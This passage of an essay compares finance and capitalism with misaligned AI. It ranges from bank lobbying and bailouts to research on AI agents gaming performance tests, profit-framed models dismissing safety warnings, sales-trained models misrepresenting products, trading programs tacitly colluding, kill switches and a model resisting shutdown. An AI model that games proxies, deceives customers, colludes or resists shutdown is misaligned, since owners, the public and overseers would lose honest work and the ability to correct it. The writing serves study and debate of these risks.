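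Lindblom's metaphor makes every such reaction sound like an injustice. If doubling the minimum wage would put many people out of work, that is a drawback of the policy, and voters are better off knowing about it. The word "prison" fits better when a law would benefit most people but would do too much harm to any country that adopted it alone. Farrelly thinks Lindblom is basically right, but that a government should go ahead with a policy when the likely benefits outweigh the punishment. Markets also depend on governments. According to The New York Review of Books, Lindblom argues in his earlier book *Politics and Markets* that markets exist only under the protection of political authority.

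### Did the gilt market bring down a government?

On 23 September 2022, the British government under Liz Truss announced £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them or publishing an independent forecast. Investors sold the pound and British government bonds. Within a month, Truss had dismissed her chancellor, his replacement had cancelled most of the tax cuts, and Truss had resigned.

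The episode is a weaker example of Lindblom's argument than it looks, because much of the fall in gilts had a more mechanical cause. Many pension funds had borrowed money to hold more gilts. Suppose a fund has £100 million of its own, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of gilts. If gilts fall by 20 per cent, it has £240 million of gilts and still owes £200 million, so its own stake is only £40 million. To bring that stake back to a third of its holdings, it has to sell £120 million of gilts, whatever its managers think of the tax cuts. Those sales push prices down further, which forces other funds to sell.

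Economists at the Bank of England later estimated that forced selling accounted for at least half of the fall. The Bank stopped it by offering to buy gilts, and bought about £19 billion of them. Truss had also lost the support of many of her own MPs, several of whom objected to cutting taxes for the highest earners.

The plan also favoured the financial industry by cancelling a rise in corporation tax and promising to abolish the limit on bankers' bonuses. An agent that wanted to protect bankers' wealth would have had good reason not to act against this government. Investors reacted to the losses they expected on gilts, and those losses had little to do with whether the policy was good for banks.

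### The tariff pause

Donald Trump announced high tariffs on imports from most countries on 2 April 2025. The S&P 500 fell by about 12 per cent in four trading days. Investors then began selling US government bonds, which they usually buy when they are frightened. On 9 April, hours after the higher rates took effect, Trump suspended most of them for 90 days and said that people in the bond market had been getting "a little queasy".

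This is stronger evidence than the gilt crisis that a market reaction can change a policy, because Trump admitted to watching the market. But his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the pause had been the strategy all along and had brought other countries to negotiate. Business leaders and Republican politicians had also been pressing for a retreat. The retreat was only partial, since Trump kept a 10 per cent tariff on most imports and raised the rate on Chinese goods to 125 per cent.

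### Too big to fail

A government can have the legal power to close a bank but be afraid to use it. A large bank handles wages and bills for millions of people, lends to companies and owes money to other banks. If it suddenly stops paying, people who never dealt with it can lose their jobs.

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, a money market fund that had lent to it could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors in similar funds rushed to withdraw their money, and companies that borrowed from those funds to cover everyday costs had trouble getting loans. On 16 September, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG to keep it from failing too.

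Rescuing a bank can be the right decision at the time and still make the next crisis more likely. Suppose closing a bank would cost the public $100 billion and saving it would cost $20 billion. The government will probably save it, and the bank's lenders can predict this years in advance. If they therefore accept 4.5 per cent interest instead of 5, a bank with $1 trillion of debt saves $5 billion a year. It gets this subsidy even in years without a rescue, and its lenders have less reason to care how much risk it takes.

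Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund put it at up to $70 billion a year in the United States and $300 billion in the euro area for 2011–12. The same year, the US Government Accountability Office compared the borrowing costs of large and smaller banks using 42 statistical models that allowed for differences in risk. Large banks appeared to borrow more cheaply in all the models for 2008 and 2009, but appeared to pay more than smaller banks in over half of them for 2011 to 2013. The office cautioned that the advantage could return if the risk of a crisis rose again. This makes sense, because a promise of rescue is worth most when people expect to need it.

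Some banks may have tried to become too big to fail. Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani studied American bank mergers between 1991 and 2004. They estimated that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra for eight deals that took them above $100 billion in assets, because people expected the government to protect banks that large. The buyers may also have expected other benefits from size, such as lower costs.

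### When governments took control

O'Reilly's phrase "all attempts" is too strong. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for about a week, then let them reopen in stages as officials judged them sound. A law passed that June created federal deposit insurance and made banks choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. J.P. Morgan, perhaps the most powerful bank in the country, chose deposits, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. About 4,000 American banks failed in 1933, but only nine insured banks failed in 1934.

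Governments have also weakened the mechanism that Lindblom described. Investors can't easily punish a reform by moving their money abroad if the law forbids it. After the Second World War, most countries restricted moving money abroad, and Britain did so until 1979. For several years in the 1960s, British holidaymakers could take only £50 out of the country. Farrelly points out that when the philosopher John Rawls worked out what justice requires, he assumed a closed society, which industry couldn't leave. Capital controls made that assumption partly true, but they had gaps. Banks in London built a huge market in dollars that American rules didn't cover.

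After 2008, governments made large banks raise more money from shareholders and write plans for their own closure. They also developed "resolution", a way to handle a failed bank while keeping its essential services running. Suppose a bank's $100 billion of assets come from $75 billion of deposits, $17 billion of bonds that can absorb losses and $8 billion of shareholders' money. If it loses $12 billion, the shareholders lose all $8 billion and the bondholders lose $4 billion. The authorities can then turn the remaining $13 billion of bonds into shares. The bank opens the next day with the bondholders as its new owners, and its depositors have lost nothing.

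Controls can weaken. In 1999, Congress repealed most of the 1933 rules separating deposits from securities, a year after Citicorp merged with the owner of an investment bank, expecting the law to change. O'Reilly reasonably concludes from regulators' slow response to CDOs before the crisis that governing such institutions takes constant vigilance, but that slowness isn't evidence that anything resisted correction.

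### Two banks that failed in 2023

On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion. The next morning they asked for about $100 billion more, and regulators closed the bank that day. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took it over and offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their normal pay, so the bank's own employees helped wind it down.

Shareholders lost almost everything, and the government didn't protect the parent company's bondholders. Most of the money in the bank was above the deposit insurance limit of $250,000 per customer, but the government decided over the weekend to protect all deposits because it feared runs on other banks. It later recovered the cost from other banks.

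Lobbying played some part in the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, urged Congress in 2015 to raise the size at which banks faced stricter rules, which it did in 2018. In a review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, but also said that the looser approach after 2018 had made supervision less effective.

Nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse, a 167-year-old bank, for 3 billion francs, less than half its market value two days earlier. The authorities also wiped out about 16 billion francs of bonds that were supposed to absorb losses, while depositors and ordinary bondholders lost nothing. A Swiss court ruled the write-off unlawful in 2025, and the regulator appealed.

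Governments can end a large bank's independence in a weekend, and its shareholders can lose nearly everything. Doing this without committing public money is harder. When UBS took over Credit Suisse, the Swiss government promised UBS up to 9 billion francs against losses, although the authorities had a resolution plan they could have used instead. The takeover also left Switzerland with a bank whose assets were about twice the size of the national economy, and which may be even harder to close.

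### American capital rules in late 2026

The "Basel III endgame" is the last part of the international bank capital standards that regulators developed after 2008. A few months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements by 16 per cent for the banks it covered. It would also have restricted banks' use of their own risk models, which German banks had used to understate their risks. Banks campaigned against the proposal and bought television advertisements during football games.

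In 2024 the Federal Reserve suggested a revised version, with an increase of 9 per cent for the largest banks. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 16 per cent, which also covered smaller banks. In March 2026 regulators dropped the 2023 plan and issued three new proposals, a change the R Street Institute describes approvingly in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). According to Koyluoglu's *Looser Basel capital rules don't mean a windfall for bank shareholders* (2026), the new proposals will reduce banks' capital burden.

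Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that the final rules would be ready shortly, but gave no date or new estimate of their effect, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

The Federal Reserve has changed its stress tests, which estimate how well banks would survive a severe recession. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's board voted 6–1 in September to average the results over two years and invite comments on the scenarios and models every year. Outsiders may catch mistakes in the models, but banks may also learn to prepare for the test instead of for a recession.

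Banks helped to shape these rules. They were still pressing for changes in June, according to The News International's *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes* (2026). *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that they also hoped regulators would raise the size thresholds for stricter rules as the economy grew. The Federal Reserve is now preparing a proposal to update many of its thresholds every five years. Bowman argues that fixed thresholds gradually catch banks that have become no larger or riskier relative to the economy, and that small banks suffer most. That is a fair point, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed that a threshold can also be too high.

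Voters also shaped the rules by electing Trump in 2024. He promoted Bowman, who had criticised the 2023 plan and had once worked at a small bank in Kansas. Some civil rights groups had also objected to the plan because they thought it would make mortgages more expensive for poorer buyers. The government still had the power to set capital rules, and the people who had won that power in an election used it to give banks much of what they wanted, which may turn out to be a mistake.

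### Is this like an AI that resists shutdown?

If a bank is an agent with a profit target, it has a reason to lobby against a rule that would reduce its profits, just as the coffee-fetching robot has a reason to avoid being destroyed. Buying other banks to become too big to fail would be even closer to the robot's behavior, because the bank would be protecting itself before anyone tried to close it. But in both cases, the managers may instead be protecting their own jobs and bonuses. One could test this by checking whether a bank keeps lobbying in the same way after its managers and their pay have changed. Igan and colleagues' data don't show whether this happens.

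The other obstacles resemble an AI's resistance only in their result. A large bank is hard to close because people depend on its services, much as hospital patients depend on electricity. The difficulty would disappear if another institution could take over the bank's payments, deposits and loans overnight, whereas an AI determined to keep running would have a reason to sabotage its replacement. The investors who left because of the pollution law would come back if a subsidy made factories at home profitable again, even if the law didn't change.

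These obstacles need different remedies. Governments can limit lobbying by requiring companies to disclose it and officials to wait before taking jobs at banks. They can agree on rules with other countries so that investors gain less by leaving, and they can make banks easier to replace. When researchers told GPT-5 to allow itself to be shut down, it stopped resisting. But even if the managers of a giant bank accepted closure just as readily, millions of people would still need their wages paid the next morning.

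## What changes when AI systems replace people in finance?

The main difference between finance and the paperclip machine is that finance depends on people. The lobbyists, managers and investors who can obstruct a regulator are people, as are the staff who carry out a bank's decisions. The machine needs nobody's help and has no reason to spare anyone, whereas a bank needs workers, savers and borrowers, and its managers can go to prison for what they do.

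### People as a restraint

Tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes for decades after they knew that smoking killed their customers, but even these companies are run by people, who would refuse to do some things. No board, workforce or group of shareholders would agree to kill their own families, however much it raised profits. People can also be punished individually. Executives who had a rival's boss murdered could go to prison for it, even though most of the benefit would go to the company.

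The usual reply is that a company can replace anyone who refuses. If one of the men in Steinbeck's novel had refused to evict the farmers, the bank would presumably have sent somebody else.

That works better when an order needs only a few willing people than when it needs many. Suppose each employee has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and telling a journalist. The chance of a plan staying secret is then 90 per cent if it needs two employees, and 8 per cent if it needs fifty. Sacking the person who talked doesn't make the plan secret again. At Wells Fargo, thousands of people took part in opening false accounts, and a newspaper found out. The practice still went on for years, because many people will do something mildly dishonest to keep a job. So human staff protect the public much better against atrocities than against mis-selling.

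Replacing people with AI agents changes the odds that an order will be refused. If fifty copies of one model all respond alike, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model refuses an order, there is a 95 per cent chance that all fifty obey. This uniformity can also help. If developers train a model to refuse reliably, a company can't get around the refusal by replacing one copy with another, although it can look for a different model that refuses less often.

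Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans to use its existing rules on senior managers to hold them responsible for wrongdoing when their banks use AI agents, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). This gives managers a good reason to supervise the agents, but it doesn't replace the clerk who would have noticed something wrong and said so.

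### If the economy stopped needing people

Usually nobody has to refuse anything, because companies make money by selling people what they want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* about losing this more ordinary protection. They call a system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and they think economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" today. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting companies. The systems also have to meet people's needs to some extent because they depend on people to run.

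In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas help supply your coffee because they want wages, and you can afford it because somebody pays you a wage too.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better than people can. A firm that insisted on human decisions would then lose business to rivals that used AI. Software works without breaks, a firm can copy it for the price of the computing power, and employers don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, so firms would have even less reason to wait for qualified people.

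Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The early signs might be encouraging. In a simplified simulation they include, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete.

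Governments could tax the AI businesses and share out the money. But a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that needs them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The businesses could also spend some of their profits on influencing the state. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or intending harm.

The argument is persuasive about wages but less so about who ends up in control. When people lose their wages, the money they would have earned goes first to the people who own the machines. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of national income, and the poorer half of households get 20 per cent of wages and 1 per cent of capital income. They then receive 12.4 per cent of all income. If wages disappeared and the distribution of capital income stayed the same, they would receive 1 per cent. In a market where each dollar counts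 as a vote, they would have about a twelfth of their former influence. That would be a disaster for most people, but control would have passed to a few rich households rather than to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues think that owners may also lose control, because AI workers would be too fast, numerous and complicated to oversee. Their argument requires AI systems to keep getting much better, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such scenarios generally assume uninterrupted progress. That assumption has held up well so far. The argument is weaker when it moves from owners not understanding their businesses to owners being unable to take money out of them, since many shareholders today collect dividends from companies whose work they couldn't explain.

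### Can companies trade only with each other?

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), partly inspired by Nick Land, describes how an economy could end up with no human customers. At first, a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customer wants to drive a child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, each time because it is cheaper. An automated fund buys the shares. Finally, the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies, and output keeps growing without benefiting anyone.

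The simplest version has two companies. One builds mining robots from steel, and the other uses them to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment. Suppose ten robots produce 100 tonnes of steel in a year and then wear out. If a robot takes 8 tonnes to build, that steel is enough for 12.5 replacements, so the loop grows by 25 per cent a year and has nearly 900 robots after twenty years. If a robot takes 12 tonnes, the steel is enough for only about eight replacements, and the loop shrinks unless somebody puts money in.

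Alexander also raises the main objection, that such a loop needs a starting point. The first companies had to sell to people, because there was nobody else. Later companies could sell to those companies, and so on, but each exists because somebody further down the chain wants something. People also provided the original capital, so they should own the shares at the end of every chain. A rich person could pay for a loop on purpose, but it is hard to see why anyone would.

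The robots also need land, ore and electricity. If people own these, they will want something in return, so the loop has to sell to them or take what it needs by force.

Alexander thinks a loop could still form by accident. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the mine could end up doing something that customers don't want at all. His example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. The race for speed in today's markets wastes resources in the same way, but it still depends on ordinary investors whose orders the fast firms can trade against.

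One of the blog's readers replied that nobody can automate the consumer. Even if AI made nearly everyone's work obsolete, the reader argued, the owners of the first machines would be extremely rich and would still want things. The reader also thought the change could happen only as fast as people put AI in charge, which would leave time to choose something else.

### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) gives a reason an economy might drift towards such a loop without anyone paying for it. In the model, machines use electricity to produce output, and each machine's software divides the output between new machines and goods for people. Every new machine contains the same software as the one that made it. The best arrangement is for each machine to replace itself once and give people everything else.

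Suppose a coding error makes some machines each produce 1.01 replacements on average instead of 1. If they start as one machine in a thousand and nothing stops them, they make up half the total after about 700 generations.

The market can stop machines that make too many copies of themselves if buyers know exactly what software each machine contains. These machines produce fewer goods for people, so their price falls and profit-seeking firms use fewer of them. Ely and Szentes prove that this keeps the efficient arrangement stable when transparency is perfect.

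Unless transparency is perfect, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only more machines and people consume nothing. This is because buyers see only a noisy signal of how well each machine works, and small errors are much harder to detect than large ones. Suppose a machine that makes a fraction x too many copies of itself gains x in growth but loses 10x² because buyers sometimes notice. At x = 0.2 it gains 0.2 and loses 0.4, so it dies out. At x = 0.01 it gains 0.01 and loses 0.001, so it spreads. If monitoring improves a hundredfold, the loss rises to 1,000x² and the 1 per cent error dies out too, but an error of 0.05 per cent still spreads. Once machines with that error have taken over, another small error can spread in the same way.

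The proof shows that prices alone can't contain self-copying software. But people in the model can only buy and sell, so they can't inspect, retrain or ban a suspicious machine. People have a larger role in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), where they help to restore AI systems after a shock. Being aligned leaves an AI system with fewer copies in normal times, so selection never favours aligned systems if people help every system equally. Selection can favour full alignment if people direct enough of their help to the aligned systems.

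Companies choose between AI models and can pick obedient ones, much as farmers breed docile cattle. Dan Hendrycks makes a related argument, that selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich find his argument "not compelling as it stands". The outcome probably depends on whether people keep making these choices. If AI agents come to select and train their successors, Ely and Szentes's model becomes much more relevant.

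### Can wages and prices keep AI agents at work?

AI agents can waste their owners' money without copying themselves. Like the boat in the lagoon, they can collect a score without doing the job. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examines how far markets would discourage this. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

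In the model, each firm has an amount A of AI capacity, and an agent decides how to use it. At a software firm, the agent can spend computing power on writing software that works, or divert it to passing performance tests without delivering the software. The owner wants only the software. The agent values both profit and the test score, so it diverts the amount b that maximises

m × profit(A − b) + ψ ln(1 + b/b₀)

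Here profit(A − b) is what the firm earns when only A − b does useful work. The second term is the proxy score, where ψ is the weight the agent gives the score and b₀ controls how quickly further cheating stops adding to it. The fraction of profit that owners expect to keep, allowing for the risk of a loss that hits every firm at once, is m.

Falling wages discourage the agents from diverting capacity. If agents everywhere divert capacity, engineers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer engineers and wages fall. Cheaper engineers make useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to go back to it. With Pinter's illustrative numbers, halving useful AI work cuts output by 13 per cent but makes the next unit of useful work 74 per cent more valuable. If wages didn't fall, the increase in value would be only 59 per cent.

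Shared risk weakens this effect. An agent that cheats may damage systems that other firms rely on, so the chance of a common loss rises with the total amount of cheating. The loss destroys income but leaves test scores as they were. The more agents cheat, the less useful work is worth to them by comparison. With the same illustrative numbers, the agent's gain from a little more of each activity is:

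| Capacity that agents divert | Useful work, ignoring shared risk | Useful work, with shared risk | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.218 | 0.133 | 0.115 |
| 50% | 0.348 | 0.032 | 0.038 |

At 10 per cent, useful work still pays better, so agents cheat less until they are diverting only about 3 per cent. At 50 per cent, the score pays better, and cheating rises to about 87 per cent. The same agents in the same economy can end up at either level, depending on what they expect the others to do. (The illustration is drastic, since the common loss destroys 99 per cent of output.)

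To find more plausible numbers, Pinter asked four AI models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to assess an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Each model gave three assessments. Under each of the twelve, the economy has only one outcome. Across these outcomes, agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent.

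This is weak evidence that AI agents will behave well. The calculation started from the models' own estimates of how much cheating would occur without any shared risk, and Pinter acknowledges that the low result is "largely an input". The calculation itself shows only that shared risk raises the result by at most 0.13 percentage points. The models' pessimistic scenarios were much worse, and two of the 36 imply a common loss with probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent.

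Pinter also gives an example in which AI takes over more of the work, and the share of tasks that need people falls from 65 to 55 per cent. Output rises by about 5 per cent and wages fall by about 11 per cent, but cheating drops from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of capacity. Wages restrain the agents less, but useful AI work has become so much more valuable that the agents do more of it anyway. More automation therefore doesn't necessarily increase cheating, although firms might respond by installing more AI and lose some of the gain.

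The model depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the agent cares at least somewhat about the firm's profit, because an agent that valued only its test score would ignore wages. The second is that all wages and profits go to people, so the model can't be used to predict whether people would lose control of the economy.

### A sentence about profit

An agent that does pursue profit may cause a different problem. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026), eight AI models played a financial assistant at an invented manufacturer. Each reviewed a document containing a borderline warning. In one document, workplace injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator pointed out that they were still below the level at which the company had to report them. A sensible reviewer could have flagged the increase or decided not to.

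In some trials, the models also read a short paragraph that began, "Your primary objective is to maximize Meridian's profitability." It told them to avoid raising routine matters or missing serious ones, but it did not tell them to play down risks.

In 3,600 trials, the paragraph made the models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the warning. The share that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent. The models nearly always noticed the risk, but with the paragraph they more often used financial reasoning to dismiss it and less often argued that an investigation would be cheaper than an accident.

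The effect exceeded 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but was close to zero for models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. So giving an AI a commercial goal doesn't inevitably produce the effect, and developers can apparently train it away. Every model reported unambiguous warnings, such as one about an immediate breach of fire safety, regardless of its instructions.

In a follow-up with four models, So removed the advice about what to report and changed only the goal. Telling the models to maximise profit increased dismissals by 8.3 points, while telling them to put safety first had almost no effect. But "sound business judgment" increased dismissals by 7.2 points, and a goal combining profit with safety increased them by 6.4, although the last figure narrowly missed statistical significance. This makes it doubtful that profit specifically is the cause. Almost any reminder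 that the models were working for a business seems to have increased dismissals. The results also suggest that adding a few words about safety to a profit goal, an easy way to follow O'Reilly's advice about several goals, may not achieve much.

The experiment had no human employees for comparison, and people told to maximise profit might have dismissed as many warnings or more. With AI, however, a company can give every copy the same instruction at once, which makes the whole organisation a little less careful on the same day.

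### Training on what customers choose

Companies can also train models directly on commercial success. El and Zou (2025) tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same real product, and another AI model, playing twenty customers, said which pitch each customer preferred. Training then made the first model more likely to write pitches like the winner. El and Zou did the same with election campaigns and social media posts.

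After one kind of training, Llama's pitches beat those of the untrained version about 56 per cent of the time, and human judges preferred them at about the same rate. The share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, a relative increase of 14 per cent but only about one more misleading pitch in 300. The paper's most alarming figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing false information rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent. In Llama's posts, that share fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

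El and Zou describe models gaining customers by becoming less honest, but their results don't always fit this pattern. With one training method, Qwen became about 57 per cent more likely to misrepresent products, while its pitches became hardly any more successful. Still, misconduct rose in nearly all the comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this, because the customers rewarded a persuasive pitch and couldn't check whether it was true. A bank that trained a sales agent on the number of accounts it opened could repeat the Wells Fargo scandal without any employee feeling guilty.

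### Trading programs that stop competing

AI trading programs may also learn not to compete with each other. Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110. The price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares they buy in total, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares and makes about $11,100. If they both hold back and buy 2,500, each makes $12,500. The price then stops at $105 instead of nearly $107, so other people can learn less from it about what the share is worth. But either trader could make about $14,100 by buying 3,750 while the other held back, so without an agreement one would expect them to stop holding back.

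In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put programs that learn by trial and error into a simulated market and gave them information about an asset's value. The programs kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating or being told to cooperate.

This happened in two ways. When random trading moved prices only a little and few other investors reacted to information, an unusual price revealed that a program had traded too heavily. The others responded by trading heavily too, which wiped out the profits, so every program learned to hold back. Dou and colleagues attribute the same result in noisier markets to a flaw in how the programs learn. A program that trades heavily and has bad luck may stop doing so for good, without learning that heavy trading is profitable on average. If all the programs have this flaw,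 they all become too cautious, which happens to be profitable for them as a group.

*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025), a Bloomberg column, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so there can't be any without agreement or intent. That is a reasonable point about the word, and it may matter in court, but investors on the other side of the trades still lose as much as they would to a cartel. The law deters human traders from fixing prices largely because someone has to make an agreement, which can leave emails and witnesses. Programs can learn to hold back without making an agreement, so there are no emails or witnesses to find.

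The study used simple programs in an artificial market and gave them plenty of time to learn about each other. Real markets have more competitors and change faster, so the effect may be smaller or absent there. Regulators still take the risk seriously. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a similar warning in November 2026, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

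### Markets that people can't understand

If programs collude in ways that nobody can explain, a regulator may not be able to tell that anything is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), a paper for the annual meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole, is about this worry. Economists have long studied asymmetric information, as when a borrower knows that their employer is about to close and the lender doesn't. The lender could understand this if told. Brunnermeier is concerned with "asymmetric understanding", where an AI agent acts on patterns that people have no concepts for, so that even an honest explanation wouldn't help them, while the agent has learned how people think by training on vast amounts of human writing.

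When tin becomes expensive today, an analyst can usually find out why. Prices would be harder to interpret if AI agents set them for reasons that nobody could reconstruct. A central bank, for example, couldn't tell whether a fall in bond prices reflected bad news or a quirk in the software. The agents might also predict the central bank better than it could predict them, and Brunnermeier suggests that they could engineer situations in which it would have to bail them out.

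One proposal is for authorities to use simple, blunt rules, because a cleverer opponent will find the gaps in complicated ones. Another is to keep part of the market separate, with people still trading in it, as a fallback if the automated part fails. Gilliam, in *AI could make markets unintelligible*, compares this to keeping cash in case a cyberattack stops electronic payments. Gilliam, who used to trade the old way, also jokes about barely remembering how. A human market that nobody uses in normal times would have few skilled traders and little money in it when it was needed, so somebody would have to pay to keep it going.

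Brunnermeier also calls kill switches partly an illusion. The Bank of England has been exploring them for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A switch can stop a program, but if banks rely on AI for payments and risk management as well as trading, stopping all of it could do more damage than the fault that prompted the shutdown.

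The paper describes a scenario without estimating how likely it is. The journalist Ann Saphir quotes Brunnermeier calling it a "tail scenario", meaning an unlikely extreme, and the paper says the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. Thain's complaint about CDOs shows that bankers already didn't understand their own products in 2008, even though people had designed every part of them. But investigators could later read the contracts and work out what had happened, which might not be possible with an AI agent.

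### How much have financial firms handed over?

For many years, computers have carried out a large share of trades, including during the Flash Crash, and lenders have used statistical scores to approve or reject routine applications. In both cases, people wrote the rules or chose what the program should predict. The newer question is whether firms let AI agents choose what to do.

In Britain, AI systems mostly don't replace people in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, found that 86 per cent of firms use AI in some form, but few use it for autonomous trading, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that about 80 per cent of firms had deployed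 AI agents, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself.

Only about 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they described their own practices. Other surveys had different results. The Cloud Security Alliance reported in June 2026 that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. The two results may not conflict, because an agent that files a document without asking has some autonomy, but far less than one that can buy $10 million of bonds. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a global survey whose results fall in between, with over half of firms experimenting with agents and about 21 per cent past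 the pilot stage.

It is hard to say how fast this is changing. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports an earlier British survey in which 2 per cent of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions and 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making. The 2 per cent in the new survey is a share of firms, not uses, so comparing the two figures doesn't show whether anything has changed. Most of the uses in the earlier survey were of minor importance.

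In November 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that if AI agents became more widely used and many reacted to similar information, they could make price swings larger and cash harder to find in a crisis, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

Firms have already given up more control over their technology than over their trades. 凤凰网 reports that outside suppliers provide 53 per cent of the AI systems that British firms consider most important, and that three companies account for 79 per cent of the cloud and computing arrangements that firms listed. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances that they were safe. When many firms share a supplier, one faulty product can disrupt them all at once, even if it has no goal. Pinter cites an example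 from American hospitals, where a study of 2,232 detected network disruption at 759 immediately after the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that contained no AI agent.

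## What can the comparison mislead people about?

As banks give more work to AI agents, finance and AI become harder to discuss separately, and people are more tempted to use one as evidence about the other. Several popular arguments do this, and most of them fail even if finance, or capitalism in general, does behave like a misaligned AI.

### If capitalism is the danger, is AI safe?

Chiang argued in 2017 that technology executives who fear a ruthless AI are picturing their own way of doing business. *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) quotes his broader 2021 remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism."

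In his reply on Slate Star Codex, Alexander accepts most of the comparison. Evolution optimises for reproductive fitness, politics for electability and capitalism for money, and all of them ignore much of what people value, so he expects a superintelligent AI to resemble them in some ways. But he can't see how the resemblance would make AI safe. He compares Chiang to someone who notices that fusion power plants would work much like stars, declares that stars are the real fusion power plants, and concludes that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant.

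If a company full of decent people can pursue market share at everyone else's expense, then a system can contain plenty of knowledge about what people value and still not act on it. This is one of the things AI researchers worry about, so the resemblance, if anything, supports their concern.

Chiang's diagnosis also amounts to accusing the executives of projection, which means seeing one's own faults in something else. Alexander, a psychiatrist, warns that amateurs use this idea to dismiss real complaints. For example, a patient says that her husband hates their children, and somebody decides that she is the one who hates them, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. Explanations based on projection are also too easy to make up. Alexander jokes that Watson and Crick imagined DNA as two strands winding round each other because they worked closely as a pair, though they were right about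 its structure.

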